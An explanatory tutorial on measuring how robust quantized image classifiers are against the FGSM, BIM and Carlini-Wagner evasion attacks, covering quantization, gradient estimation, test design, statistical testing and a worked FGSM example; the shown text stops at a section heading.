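# Testing quantized image classifiers with the FGSM, BIM and Carlini-Wagner evasion attacks

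## Image classifiers, reduced precision and evasion attacks

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "cat" or "truck", to a picture based on its pixel values. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through long chains of simple arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, are set by training on labelled images. An evasion attack changes an input at test time in an attempt to make a trained model mislabel it. The change can be too small for a person to notice.

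Training normally uses 32-bit floating-point numbers. Phones, cameras and sensors often lack the resources for them, so engineers round the network's numbers to 8 bits or fewer, a step called quantization. The rounded network computes a slightly different function from the original, and researchers have disagreed about how this affects its resistance to attack. Several earlier studies found quantized networks as robust as full-precision ones, or more so. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, suspect that conventional attacks are poorly suited to quantized hardware and so make it look safer than it is. Research in this area often uses the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method and the Carlini-Wagner attack. Rounding interferes with the gradients that all three attacks depend on.

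### From pixels to a loss

To the program, an image is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes that many of these tests use, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each. That makes 3,072 numbers, which testers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. The network turns the list into one score per class, the logit, which can be any real number. A function named softmax then turns the logits z_1 to z_K into probabilities:

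p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + ... + exp(z_K))

Softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the program returns the most probable class. Softmax preserves order, so this is also the class with the largest logit. The margin is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, and the label is correct when the margin is above zero.

Suppose a three-class model gives a photograph of a cat the logits 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "truck". The margin is 1, and the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Training usually measures the error as a single number, the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the true class's probability. Here the loss is 0.41. It is zero when the true class has probability 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. A training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights,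 which is a list with one slope per weight, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It computes all the slopes by backpropagation, a single backward pass through the layers that multiplies slopes by the chain rule.

An attack also uses the gradient of the loss, but it changes the input instead of the weights, which the attacker cannot alter at test time. The attacker computes the gradient with respect to the pixel values and changes the pixels to increase the loss. Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, write this input gradient as a product of two factors. The first is the error signal, which is the list of predicted probabilities minus the correct answer (1 for the true class, 0 for every other). The second is the Jacobian, a table of the slopes of every logit with respect to every pixel value.

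In the cat example, the error signal is (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090). If raising one pixel value lowers the "cat" logit at a rate of 3, raises the "dog" logit at a rate of 2 and leaves the "truck" logit unchanged, the slope of the loss for that pixel value is 0.335 × 3 + 0.245 × 2, or about 1.5. Raising the value by 0.01 therefore adds about 0.015 to the loss. This increase is small, but an attacker can shift all 3,072 values at once, each in the direction that raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method and the basic iterative method use this gradient directly. The Carlini-Wagner attack differentiates a different quantity, built from the logits, but it also needs a backward pass to the pixels.

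### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can see

An adversarial example is an input that an evasion attack produces, and it counts as successful only if the model mislabels it. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, include mislabelling in their definition of an adversarial example, whereas *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* (2024) applies the term to every output of an attack algorithm, whether or not it fools the model. Under both definitions, the change to the input has to be small, and a tester either limits its size in advance or measures it afterwards.

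The idea of evasion attacks is older than deep learning. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the idea to work from 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013, two groups, led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, independently found that following gradients is an effective way to make inputs that fool a classifier.

A targeted attack tries to make the classifier give a wrong label chosen beforehand, such as "truck" for a picture of a cat, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. Targeted attacks are often harder to carry out, so Bernhard and colleagues consider it a stronger claim to say that a defence holds against untargeted attacks. They test quantized models with untargeted attacks, as does *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks*.

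The attacker's access to the model matters as much as the goal. A white-box attacker knows the architecture and weights and can compute gradients. Few real attackers know that much, but as NIST explains, the main reason to assume they do is to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. When these include a full set of confidence scores, the attacker can estimate gradients by making small changes to the input, but with only the label, the attacker has to search along the boundary between two classes.

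Definitions of "gray-box" differ. NIST uses the term for partial knowledge of the model, for example of the architecture but not the weights, and classifies attacks that read confidence scores as black-box. Huckelberry and colleagues call score-reading attacks gray-box and reserve "black-box" for attacks that see only labels. They assume that deployed chips output only labels, because many accelerators for tiny devices return nothing else.

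Bernhard and colleagues point out that an attacker may know a network's exact architecture, since many products reuse a few popular designs, without knowing how many bits the manufacturer used on the chip, which rounding method it chose or what else its engineers removed. In their main scenario, the attacker crafts adversarial images on the public full-precision model and hopes they also fool the quantized copy in a phone.

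### Why models use fewer bits

The most obvious reason to reduce precision is to save memory. The microcontroller that Bernhard and colleagues take as typical has at most 2 megabytes of permanent storage, enough for about half a million 32-bit weights or two million 8-bit ones. According to *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021), going from 32 to 8 bits reduces memory use by a factor of 4 and the computation needed for matrix multiplication, which takes up most of a network's running time, by a factor of 16.

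Reduced precision saves energy in both arithmetic and memory access. *Binarized Neural Networks* (Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues, 2016) reproduces rough figures from 2014 for chips of that period. Multiplying two 8-bit integers took 0.2 picojoules, compared with 3.7 for two 32-bit floating-point numbers. Fetching 64 bits from main memory took 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, hundreds of times more than either multiplication, so a network saves more energy by fetching less data than by using simpler multiplications. Most accelerators for tiny devices, including Google's Coral Edge TPU and Qualcomm's Hexagon NPU, run only quantized networks, according to Huckelberry and colleagues.

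*Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (Jacob, Kligys and colleagues, 2017) describes how a chip can run a network without floating-point arithmetic. Each stored integer q represents the real number S(q − Z), where S is the step size and Z is the integer that represents zero. If S = 0.02 and Z = 128, the integer 150 represents 0.44. A layer multiplies 8-bit weights by 8-bit inputs, adds the products in a 32-bit integer to avoid overflow, and rescales the sum to 8 bits for the next layer.

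Integer-only arithmetic requires the activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, to be integers as well. Full quantization rounds both weights and activations. Weight-only quantization leaves the activations in floating point, and Jacob and colleagues note that such methods mainly save storage and do less to reduce computation. Rounding activations can also lower accuracy further. In the CIFAR-10 models of Bernhard and colleagues, the full-precision network labelled 89% of test images correctly, a network with 1-bit weights 88%, and one with 1-bit weights and activations 79%. The gap nearly closed at 2 bits and above.

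Engineers can round a network after training, which is called post-training quantization, or train it with the rounding in place. Post-training quantization is quick and needs little data, perhaps 500 to 1,000 unlabelled images for choosing the ranges. At 8 bits it is usually enough, and Nagel and colleagues lost at most 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on the image classifiers they tried. It works less well at low bit-widths. When they rounded the weights and activations of ResNet18, a common classifier, to 4 bits with a simple choice of ranges, it classified under 10% of ImageNet validation images correctly. After further training with rounding in place, it reached 68.4%, compared with 69.7% at full precision.

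In that second method, quantization-aware training, the program keeps every weight in floating point and rounds a copy each time it runs the network forward. The rounded values are usually still stored as 32-bit numbers, but they are restricted to a coarse grid. Much of the research on attacks uses such simulated models. *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks*, for example, uses models that reproduce the effect of rounding to between 1 and 16 bits but run no faster. Quantization-aware training also produces different weights from those of the full-precision baseline, so any difference between the two models may come from the training run as well as the bit-width.

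### The DoReFa rounding rule

Both of those attack studies quantize with a rule from Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *DoReFa-Net*. For a number x between 0 and 1 and a bit-width n, it is

Q(x, n) = round((2^n − 1)x) / (2^n − 1)

With n bits a computer can represent 2^n values. The rule spaces them evenly from 0 to 1, which leaves 2^n − 1 steps between them, and moves x to the nearest. For x = 0.45 it gives:

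| Bits n | Steps 2^n − 1 | Steps × 0.45 | Nearest integer | Q(0.45, n) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.35 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.117 |
| 4 | 15 | 6.75 | 7 | 0.467 | 0.017 |
| 8 | 255 | 114.75 | 115 | 0.451 | 0.001 |

The error is at most half a step, which is 0.5 at 1 bit and about 0.002 at 8 bits. This is partly why 8-bit models behave so much like their originals.

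A bounded activation function keeps activations between 0 and 1, as the rule requires. Weights can be negative, so Zhou and colleagues first map them to the range 0 to 1, round them, and rescale the result to the range −1 to 1. For 1-bit weights, they keep only each weight's sign and multiply it by the average magnitude of the layer's weights. In most of their experiments, they did not quantize the weights of the first and last layers, because doing so could reduce accuracy and would save little. The attack studies mostly do the same, so a "2-bit model" in this literature usually has full-precision weights in its first and last layers.

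Binarized networks are the extreme case of reduced precision, with every weight and activation except the input image set to either +1 or −1. They need 1/32 of the memory of a 32-bit network and replace most multiplications with single-bit operations.

### A staircase has no useful slope

The rounding rule is a staircase when plotted against x. At 2 bits, every x between 1/6 and 1/2 gives the same output, 0.333. Moving x from 0.45 to 0.46 does not change the output, so the slope there is zero. At x = 0.5 the output jumps to 0.667, and the slope is undefined. The same holds at 8 bits, with more and smaller steps.

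Rounding has zero slope almost everywhere. Because backpropagation multiplies slopes, every weight's gradient would be zero and training would not change the weights. The straight-through estimator avoids this by rounding as usual on the forward pass but treating rounding as if it had slope 1 on the backward pass. Suppose the program stores a floating-point weight of 0.45, which the 2-bit network rounds to 0.333. If the loss has slope −0.8 with respect to the rounded value, the program applies that slope to the stored value. With a step size of 0.1, the stored weight moves to 0.53, and the network now uses 0.667. Smaller updates may not change the rounded value immediately, but they add up in the stored weight until it crosses a rounding threshold.

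*Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits the straight-through estimator to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton and notes that its gradient estimate is biased. The estimate has the right sign through a single layer, but not necessarily through several. Practical versions usually add a cut-off, setting the slope to 1 inside the range that the quantization grid covers and 0 outside it. Courbariaux and colleagues found that their binarized networks did significantly worse without this cut-off.

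The name is not used consistently either. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) separates the crude rule, a constant slope of about 1, from a more principled estimator for units that fire at random. In tests of quantized classifiers, the name generally refers to the crude rule. This rule is still widely used, but *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026) notes that there is no unique choice of estimator, and the choice can affect accuracy. In that study's networks, accuracy stayed below roughly 93% with the slope-1 version in the hidden layer and rose above 98% with another estimator there.

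Rounding also interferes with gradient-based attacks when the model rounds its activations. If only the weights are quantized, the input gradient is ordinary, because the weights are constants during an attack. In a fully quantized model, the path from the loss back to the pixels passes through the rounding of every activation, which leaves no useful input gradient. Attacks on simulated, fully quantized models usually get around this by reusing the straight-through slope from training, as the Carlini-Wagner attack did in the tests by Bernhard and colleagues. The attacker then follows the slope of a smoother function than the one that assigns the labels, which can send the attack in the wrong direction.

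### Bits per pixel, per weight and per activation

"Precision" can refer to the image as well as the model. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that digital photographs commonly store 8 bits per colour value, so they discard any detail finer than 1/255 of the range. This limit comes from the camera or the file, so it applies to an attack whatever the model's bit-width. If an attack shifts a stored pixel value by less than half of 1/255, about 0.002, saving the picture in 8-bit format removes the change.

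A model's weights and activations have their own bit-widths, which designers set separately. One network from Zhou and colleagues had 1-bit weights and 2-bit activations and labelled 46.1% of ImageNet validation images correctly. They also rounded the gradients to 6 bits during training, but the trained model doesn't use gradients to classify images. Nagel and colleagues write W4A8 for 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations. Papers on attacks tend to give a single bit-width, and what it covers varies. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks*, an 8-bit model has 8-bit weights and activations, while Bernhard and colleagues report results for each bit-width twice, once with only the weights rounded and once with both. The binarized network of Courbariaux and colleagues has 1-bit weights and activations, but its input images have 8 bits per colour value.

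## Setting up a comparison between precisions

A 32-bit model and its quantized copy usually differ in more than the number of bits. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks*, the 32-bit CIFAR-10 model labelled 12% of images correctly under the fast gradient sign method, the 1-bit model 14% and the 16-bit model 37%. Rounding to 16 bits moves an activation by less than 0.00001, so it is unlikely to explain why the 16-bit model was about three times as accurate as the 32-bit one. Differences in the activation function or between training runs seem more likely causes. A tester can rule out most of these differences, but only by planning for them before running any attack.

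### Matching the models

The baseline and the quantized models should share an architecture, a training set and a training recipe (the optimizer, the learning rates and any alterations to the training images). The quantized models should also share a quantization method. In 2019, Bernhard and colleagues tested one architecture with three methods: the DoReFa rule at 2, 3 and 4 bits, one binarization method for 1-bit weights, and another for 1-bit weights and activations. Any difference between their 1-bit and 2-bit models may therefore be due to the method rather than the precision.

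The choice of quantization method matters most at low bit-widths. *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (2026) applied two post-training methods, AdaLog and PTQ4ViT, to image classifiers and tested them on ImageNet photographs degraded by effects such as noise and blur. The AdaLog and PTQ4ViT models classified 53.9% and 54.4% of images correctly at 8 bits, 47.3% and 18.9% at 4 bits, and 28.4% and 0.4% at 3 bits. These were ordinary corruptions rather than attacks, but a tester who switched methods between bit-widths could easily mistake such a gap for an effect of precision. The way a method scales numbers to its grid can also matter. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) found that dynamic scaling preserved clean accuracy but generally made quantized models less resistant to noise.

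The comparison also needs to control for the activation function. The usual choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. As *PACT* (2018) explains, its output has no upper limit, so a few bits have to cover a very wide range. Quantized networks therefore often clip activations at a maximum, which is 1 for the DoReFa rule. Clipping affects an attack even without rounding, because an activation above the maximum has slope zero and passes no gradient back to the pixels. If the 32-bit baseline uses plain ReLU, the difference between its score and the quantized model's reflects both clipping and rounding.

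A second 32-bit model, trained with the same clipping but no rounding, can separate the two effects. Any gap between the two 32-bit models reflects the clipping, and any gap between the clipped 32-bit model and the quantized one reflects the rounding. *PACT* used this kind of design to study training, comparing ReLU and clipped versions of one CIFAR-10 network, each with and without quantization. Some evidence suggests that the activation function also matters under attack. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) tested small handwritten-digit classifiers against the fast gradient sign method, at weight precisions from 1 to 10 bits and with three activation functions. ReLU gave the best overall protection, especially at 1 bit.

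These studies usually keep the first and last layers at full precision, so their scores are for a partly quantized network, and a chip that runs every layer in integers may behave differently. The choice of which layers to quantize should be the same at every bit-width.

Training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order, so the same procedure run twice at 32 bits produces two different networks with somewhat different attack scores. A tester needs several training runs per bit-width to measure that variation. *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* averaged three runs of each attack, but each run drew a new sample of images, which measures variation between images and not between trained networks. At 8 bits, post-training quantization is an option that requires less training, because the 32-bit and 8-bit models come from the same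 training run.

### Choosing the images

A model makes some mistakes without any attack, and a tester has to decide how to count them. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) separates three scores. Clean accuracy covers all images before the attack. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct images that the attack turns into errors. Adversarial accuracy covers all images again, with the attack applied only to those that the model had right. It follows that

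adversarial accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Suppose an attack fools each model on exactly half of the images that the model labels correctly. Bernhard and colleagues' 32-bit CIFAR-10 model, with 89% clean accuracy, would fall to 44.5%, and their fully binarized model, with 79%, would fall to 39.5%. The 5-point gap comes entirely from the difference in clean accuracy. If the tester also attacks images that the model initially mislabels, this calculation is only approximate, because an attack occasionally changes a wrong label to the right one.

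Distances have the same problem. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out that if a classifier is 80% accurate, an attack that accepts any wrong label needs no change on 20% of images. For ImageNet, they therefore used 1,000 images that their model labelled correctly.

Attacking only the images that a model classifies correctly works well for a single model but can mislead in a comparison. *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* selected images this way, so each bit-width had its own set. A less accurate model tends to misclassify the harder images, which leaves it with an easier set and may make it look more robust than it is.

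A direct comparison is fairest on images that every model labels correctly, but this set shrinks as models are added. In the tests by Bernhard and colleagues, the four fully quantized models all agreed with the 32-bit model on 75% of the CIFAR-10 test images that it labelled correctly. That leaves about two-thirds of the test set, probably the easier images. It seems best to attack every test image once, save the result for each image, and then calculate scores for both the full set and the shared set.

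These steps are still necessary when the models have the same clean accuracy, because matching clean accuracy does not predict how they will compare under attack. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) attacked an entire test set and found that a quantized model could lose no accuracy on clean images and still be much easier to fool than its full-precision original.

### Converting perturbation sizes

Papers state the perturbation limit on different scales. Bernhard and colleagues used 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, while *Defensive Quantization* used 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Multiplying 0.03 by 255 gives about 7.7, so the two limits are close.

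An L-infinity limit of ε also limits the L2 distance to ε√n, where n is the number of values in the image. The distance reaches this maximum when every value changes by ε, because the squared changes then add up to nε². For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, √n is about 55.4.

| Limit, 0 to 1 scale | Limit in pixel levels | L2 distance if every value changes by the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 0.55 |
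| 0.03 | 7.7 | 1.66 |
| 0.031 (8/255) | 8 | 1.74 |
| 0.05 | 12.8 | 2.77 |

This gives a quick check on an attack program. The fast gradient sign method normally moves every value by the full limit. At a limit of 0.03, Bernhard and colleagues measured an L2 distance of 1.65, just under the maximum because a pixel value cannot go below 0 or above 1. The shortfall is larger for MNIST digits, which have 784 values and mostly black backgrounds. At a limit of 0.25 the maximum is 7.0, but *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* reports distances between 5.1 and 5.2, most likely because the attack could not darken pixels that were already black.

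The same L2 distance can result from very different changes. A distance of 1 could mean one value going from 0 to 1, or all 3,072 values in a 32 by 32 colour image shifting by 0.018. Distances also grow with image size, so Carlini and Wagner warn against comparing them directly between datasets. For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, a limit of 0.03 on the change to each value allows an L2 distance of up to 15.5.

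Preprocessing is a common source of mistakes. Many classifiers normalize each pixel value before the first layer by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a change of 0.03 in the image becomes 0.12 after normalization. A tester who applies the 0.03 limit to the normalized values allows a change of only 0.0075 in the image, a quarter of what was intended. According to *Testing the limits* (Zarras et al., 2025), an attack must reproduce the model's normalization, resizing and data types exactly, or the gradients will be wrong.

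These distances only roughly approximate what an attacker might do to a real picture. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues defend them in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), arguing that a model that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. However, withstanding small changes does not show that a model would withstand realistic ones.

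### Keeping the input format the same

Every model in the comparison should receive images with the same number of bits per colour value, because a coarse input grid can block an attack by itself. Kim, Knitter and colleagues (2026) state in *Quantum Parity Representations* that when a classifier rounds its inputs and the original values lie on the grid, rounding is guaranteed to remove any change smaller than half a step. This offers little protection on the 8-bit grid of an ordinary photograph. On a 4-bit grid, half a step is 1/30, or about 0.033, so every attack limited to changes of 0.03 would fail, whatever the precision of the weights.

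The guarantee no longer holds when the original picture has a finer grid than the model's input. If a 4-bit input stage receives an 8-bit photograph, level 8 of 255 rounds down to 0 and level 9 rounds up to 1/15, so a one-level change of 0.004 becomes 0.067. Rounding can also erase a small change, when both levels round to the same value.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, measured the effect of input format by comparing an ordinary network with a similar one that first turned every pixel black or white. Under their strongest combination of attacks with an L-infinity limit of 0.3, the ordinary network classified 0% of images correctly and the one with black-and-white input classified 64% correctly. With an L2 limit of 1.5, the advantage disappeared, and the networks scored 8% and 3% respectively. An attacker with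 an L2 limit can concentrate the change on a few pixels and push those past the threshold. A tester who gave low-bit models low-bit images and reported only L-infinity results might attribute protection to the weights when it came from the input.

### Accuracy at a limit and distance to an error

Carlini and colleagues describe two common ways to define robustness. One is the model's worst-case performance within a perturbation limit ε. The other is the average or median, across images, of d, the smallest change that makes the model misclassify an image. The first, when measured as adversarial accuracy, is the share of images with d greater than ε. It therefore falls as ε increases, and reaches 50% when ε equals the median d.

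Attacks can only estimate this curve. A search may miss the smallest change that fools the classifier, so the measured distances and adversarial accuracies are usually too high. The fast gradient sign method and the basic iterative method work within a fixed limit on the size of the change, so adversarial accuracy is the natural score for them. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed limit and searches for a small change. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting distances for attacks of this kind, since a success rate means little when the attacker can change the image as much as necessary.

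The choice of perturbation limit can determine which model looks more robust. Schott and colleagues compared two defended MNIST models at an L-infinity limit of 0.3, where the first kept 88% accuracy and the second 77%. The first model's developers had optimized it for exactly that limit. At 0.35 the second model would have scored higher, and its median adversarial distance was also larger, at 0.44 compared with 0.34. Testers can avoid this problem by measuring accuracy at several limits and plotting the curve.

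If a test uses only one perturbation limit, it should leave the baseline's accuracy near the middle of the range, because models that all score close to 0% or 100% are hard to tell apart. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) chose a separate L-infinity limit for each model so that the best attack left about 50% accuracy. That is fine for comparing attacks on one model, but to compare precisions, a tester should choose the limit on the 32-bit model and apply it to all the others.

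### Why averages over successes mislead

Many papers report the average distance over successful attacks only. This leaves out the images that the attack could not crack, which tend to be the ones that need the largest changes. Consider five images and two models:

| | Distances found | Average over successes | Median, failures as infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
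| Model B | 0.2, 0.4, fail, fail, fail | 0.3 | infinite |

By the average, model B looks less than half as robust as model A, although the attack failed on most of its images.

An attack with a smaller average distance can also succeed less often. Carlini and Wagner tried several formulas for guiding their attack on MNIST. For the hardest target labels, one formula had an average L2 distance of 2.93 but succeeded on only 18% of images. Another had an average of 6.03 and succeeded on all of them, and they adopted a version of it.

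A more extreme case comes from Bernhard and colleagues, who also ran ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients by testing small changes to the input. ZOO always succeeded against the 32-bit CIFAR-10 model, with an average L2 distance of 0.72. The average distance was only 0.13 against the fully quantized 2-bit model, but that model's adversarial accuracy was 83%, compared with 87% on clean images, so the attack had caused new errors on only about 4% of images. Bernhard and colleagues attribute the small distances to ZOO's better estimates of the gradient where it succeeded. That may be right, but the distances could also be small because the attack succeeded only on the easiest images, or because images that were misclassified from the start were counted as successes with a distance of zero.

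Schott and colleagues use a median that avoids most of these problems. They assign a distance of 0 to images the model already mislabels and an infinite distance to failed attacks. An infinite median means the attack failed on more than half of the images. A tester can then report the 25th percentile instead, along with the number of failures. An infinite median may also reflect a weak attack. On the network with black-and-white input, one version of the basic iterative method had an infinite median, while taking the best attack for each image gave a median of 0.34.

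### How large a difference has to be

In the tests by Bernhard and colleagues on 1,000 random images, the basic iterative method left the 32-bit CIFAR-10 model with 7% accuracy and the fully quantized 2-bit model with 6%. The standard error of a share p measured on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 0.8 percentage points for each score. For two independent samples, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, or 1.1 points here, so the observed 1-point difference could easily be due to chance. On all 10,000 test images, the standard error of the difference would fall to 0.35 points, and the same 1-point difference would be hard to attribute to chance.

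The standard error formula is unreliable when accuracy is near zero, as it often is under strong attacks. If a model gets 0 of 1,000 attacked images right, the estimated standard error is zero, as if the accuracy were known exactly. The Wilson interval works better in such cases. *MRI-Eval* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on medical scanning, uses it for all its scores. With 1,000 images, the 95% Wilson interval is 0 to 0.4% for an accuracy of 0%, 4.7% to 7.6% for 6%, and 5.6% to 8.8% for 7%.

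Attacking the same images on both models allows a more sensitive test. Some images are hard to attack on any model, and a paired test removes that shared variation by looking only at images where the models differ. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends McNemar's test for this purpose over a test that treats the two scores as independent. Let b be the number of images that only the first model labels correctly under attack, and c the number that only the second does. If the models are equally robust, b and c should be about equal. The test statistic is

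χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and values above 3.84 correspond to a p-value below 0.05. When b + c is under 25, *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) and *MRI-Eval* both switch to an exact calculation, which treats each differing image as a coin toss.

McNemar's test compares two models using the images that only one of them classifies correctly, so a reader needs the result for each image and cannot run the test from published percentages alone. Suppose two models correctly classify 70 and 60 of the same 1,000 attacked images. If both are correct on 20 images, then only the first is correct on 50 (b) and only the second on 40 (c), which gives χ² = 0.9 with continuity correction and p = 0.34. If both are correct on 55 images, then b = 15 and c = 5, and the exact test gives p = 0.04.

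Testing many pairs produces false alarms. Three attacks at six bit-widths make 18 comparisons with the baseline. If precision had no effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 60% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. A simple correction, which *MRI-Eval* applies to its category results, is to multiply each p-value by the number of tests. This would raise the 0.04 above to about 0.75.

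McNemar's test also does not account for variation between training runs. A low p-value is evidence that the two networks being compared differ, but two networks trained separately at the same precision might differ just as much. The repeated training runs are needed to tell whether the difference is due to bit-width.

### A reporting checklist

Several of these items come from the longer checklist of Carlini and colleagues, who caution that following theirs is neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound evaluation. A report on attacks across precisions should:

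- give the bit-widths of weights, activations and input images, and name the layers that stay at 32 bits;
- name the quantization method and the activation function at each bit-width, and include a 32-bit control with the same clipping;
- say whether quantization took place during or after training, and give the score of every training run;
- give each model's clean accuracy on the images in the test;
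- say how many images there were, how the tester chose them, and whether every model faced the same ones;
- state the distance measure, the scale of the pixel values, and whether the limit applies before or after preprocessing;
- describe what the attacker knows and wants, and list all attack settings;
- plot adversarial accuracy over a range of limits, or give the median distance with failures as infinite, plus the failure count;
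- give an interval for each score, a paired test for each claimed difference, and the total number of comparisons;
- publish the trained models, the code and the result for each image.

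## The fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss once, then moves every pixel value by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it in 2014. It requires the least computation of the three attacks and is the easiest to derive.

### Deriving the attack

Write J(x, y) for the loss on an image x with true label y, and g for the gradient of that loss with respect to the n pixel values. The attacker wants a change η that makes J(x + η, y) as large as possible while no pixel value moves by more than ε. Solving this exactly is impractical for a large network, so FGSM replaces the loss with its linear approximation around the image:

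J(x + η, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g_1η_1 + ... + g_nη_n

The first term is fixed, and each η_i appears in only one of the others, so the attacker can choose the changes one pixel value at a time. The product g_iη_i is largest when η_i has the same sign as g_i and is as big as the limit allows. That gives η_i = ε·sign(g_i), and the attacked image is

x' = clip(x + ε·sign(g))

where clip replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. Clipping does not spoil the solution, because the best choice for each pixel value is still the furthest point it can reach in the right direction.

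The sign function discards the size of each slope, so a pixel value with a slope of 0.001 moves as far as one with a slope of 5. This doesn't weaken the attack, because the limit applies to each value separately and moving one value doesn't reduce how far another can move. A slope of exactly zero has sign 0, so that value doesn't change. Without the straight-through estimator, a fully quantized model has zero gradient everywhere, so FGSM returns the original image and the adversarial accuracy equals the clean accuracy.

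The attack needs one forward and one backward pass per image. The targeted version costs the same. It uses the gradient of the loss for a chosen wrong label t, and subtracts the step in order to lower that loss:

x' = clip(x − ε·sign(gradient of J(x, t)))

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) target the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. They also describe a version for L2 limits, which divides the gradient by its L2 length and multiplies the result by ε, so input values with larger gradients change more.

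The attack code is worth checking against the formula. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) describes a widely used collection of attack programs, but its printed formula for FGSM leaves out the sign function. An attack written from that formula would barely change an image that the model classifies confidently, because the slopes are then close to zero. The tester should notice the error because the L2 distance would be far below ε√n.

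### A worked example with four pixels

Take a linear classifier with two classes and an image of four pixels, x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.3). The margin of the true class is the weighted sum of the pixel values with weights w = (2, −1, 1, −2):

2 × 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.7

With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), and its derivative with respect to each pixel is −0.33 times that pixel's weight. The attack therefore lowers pixels with positive weights and raises those with negative weights.

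| Pixel | Value | Weight | Slope of the loss | Change at ε = 0.12 | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 2 | −0.66 | −0.12 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −1 | 0.33 | +0.12 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.33 | −0.12 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.3 | −2 | 0.66 | +0.12 | 0.42 |

Each pixel change reduces the margin by ε times the absolute value of that pixel's weight. These absolute values add up to 6, so the margin falls from 0.7 by 6ε and reaches zero at ε = 0.7/6, or about 0.117. At ε = 0.12 the margin is −0.02, and the classifier mislabels the image. The L2 distance between the original and altered images is √(4 × 0.12²) = 0.24. Of the 16 ways to move the four pixels up or down by 0.12, only this one flips the label.

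Here the attack finds the change within the limit that raises the loss most, even though the loss is curved. The linear approximation gives a loss of 0.64 after the attack, and the true value is 0.70. This error doesn't change the attack, because the loss rises whenever the margin falls and the margin is a linear function of the pixels, so the best direction is the same everywhere. A failed attack therefore proves that no adversarial example exists within the limit. At ε = 0.11, for example, the margin is still 0.04 after the attack.

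FGSM is optimal only for an L-infinity limit. The smallest L2 change that brings this margin to zero moves each pixel in proportion to its weight and has an L2 length of 0.221, compared with 0.233 for FGSM. It moves two of the pixels by 0.14, more than an L-infinity limit of 0.12 allows.

In a deep network, the gradient changes with the image because some ReLU units switch on or off. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, point out that FGSM is sure to find the worst change if the gradient is constant throughout the region that the limit allows. To see how nearly this holds, they compute the cosine of the angle between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point in the region. The average cosine, which they call gradient alignment, is 1 if the gradient always has the same direction and about 0 if the two directions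 are unrelated.

### The results from 2014

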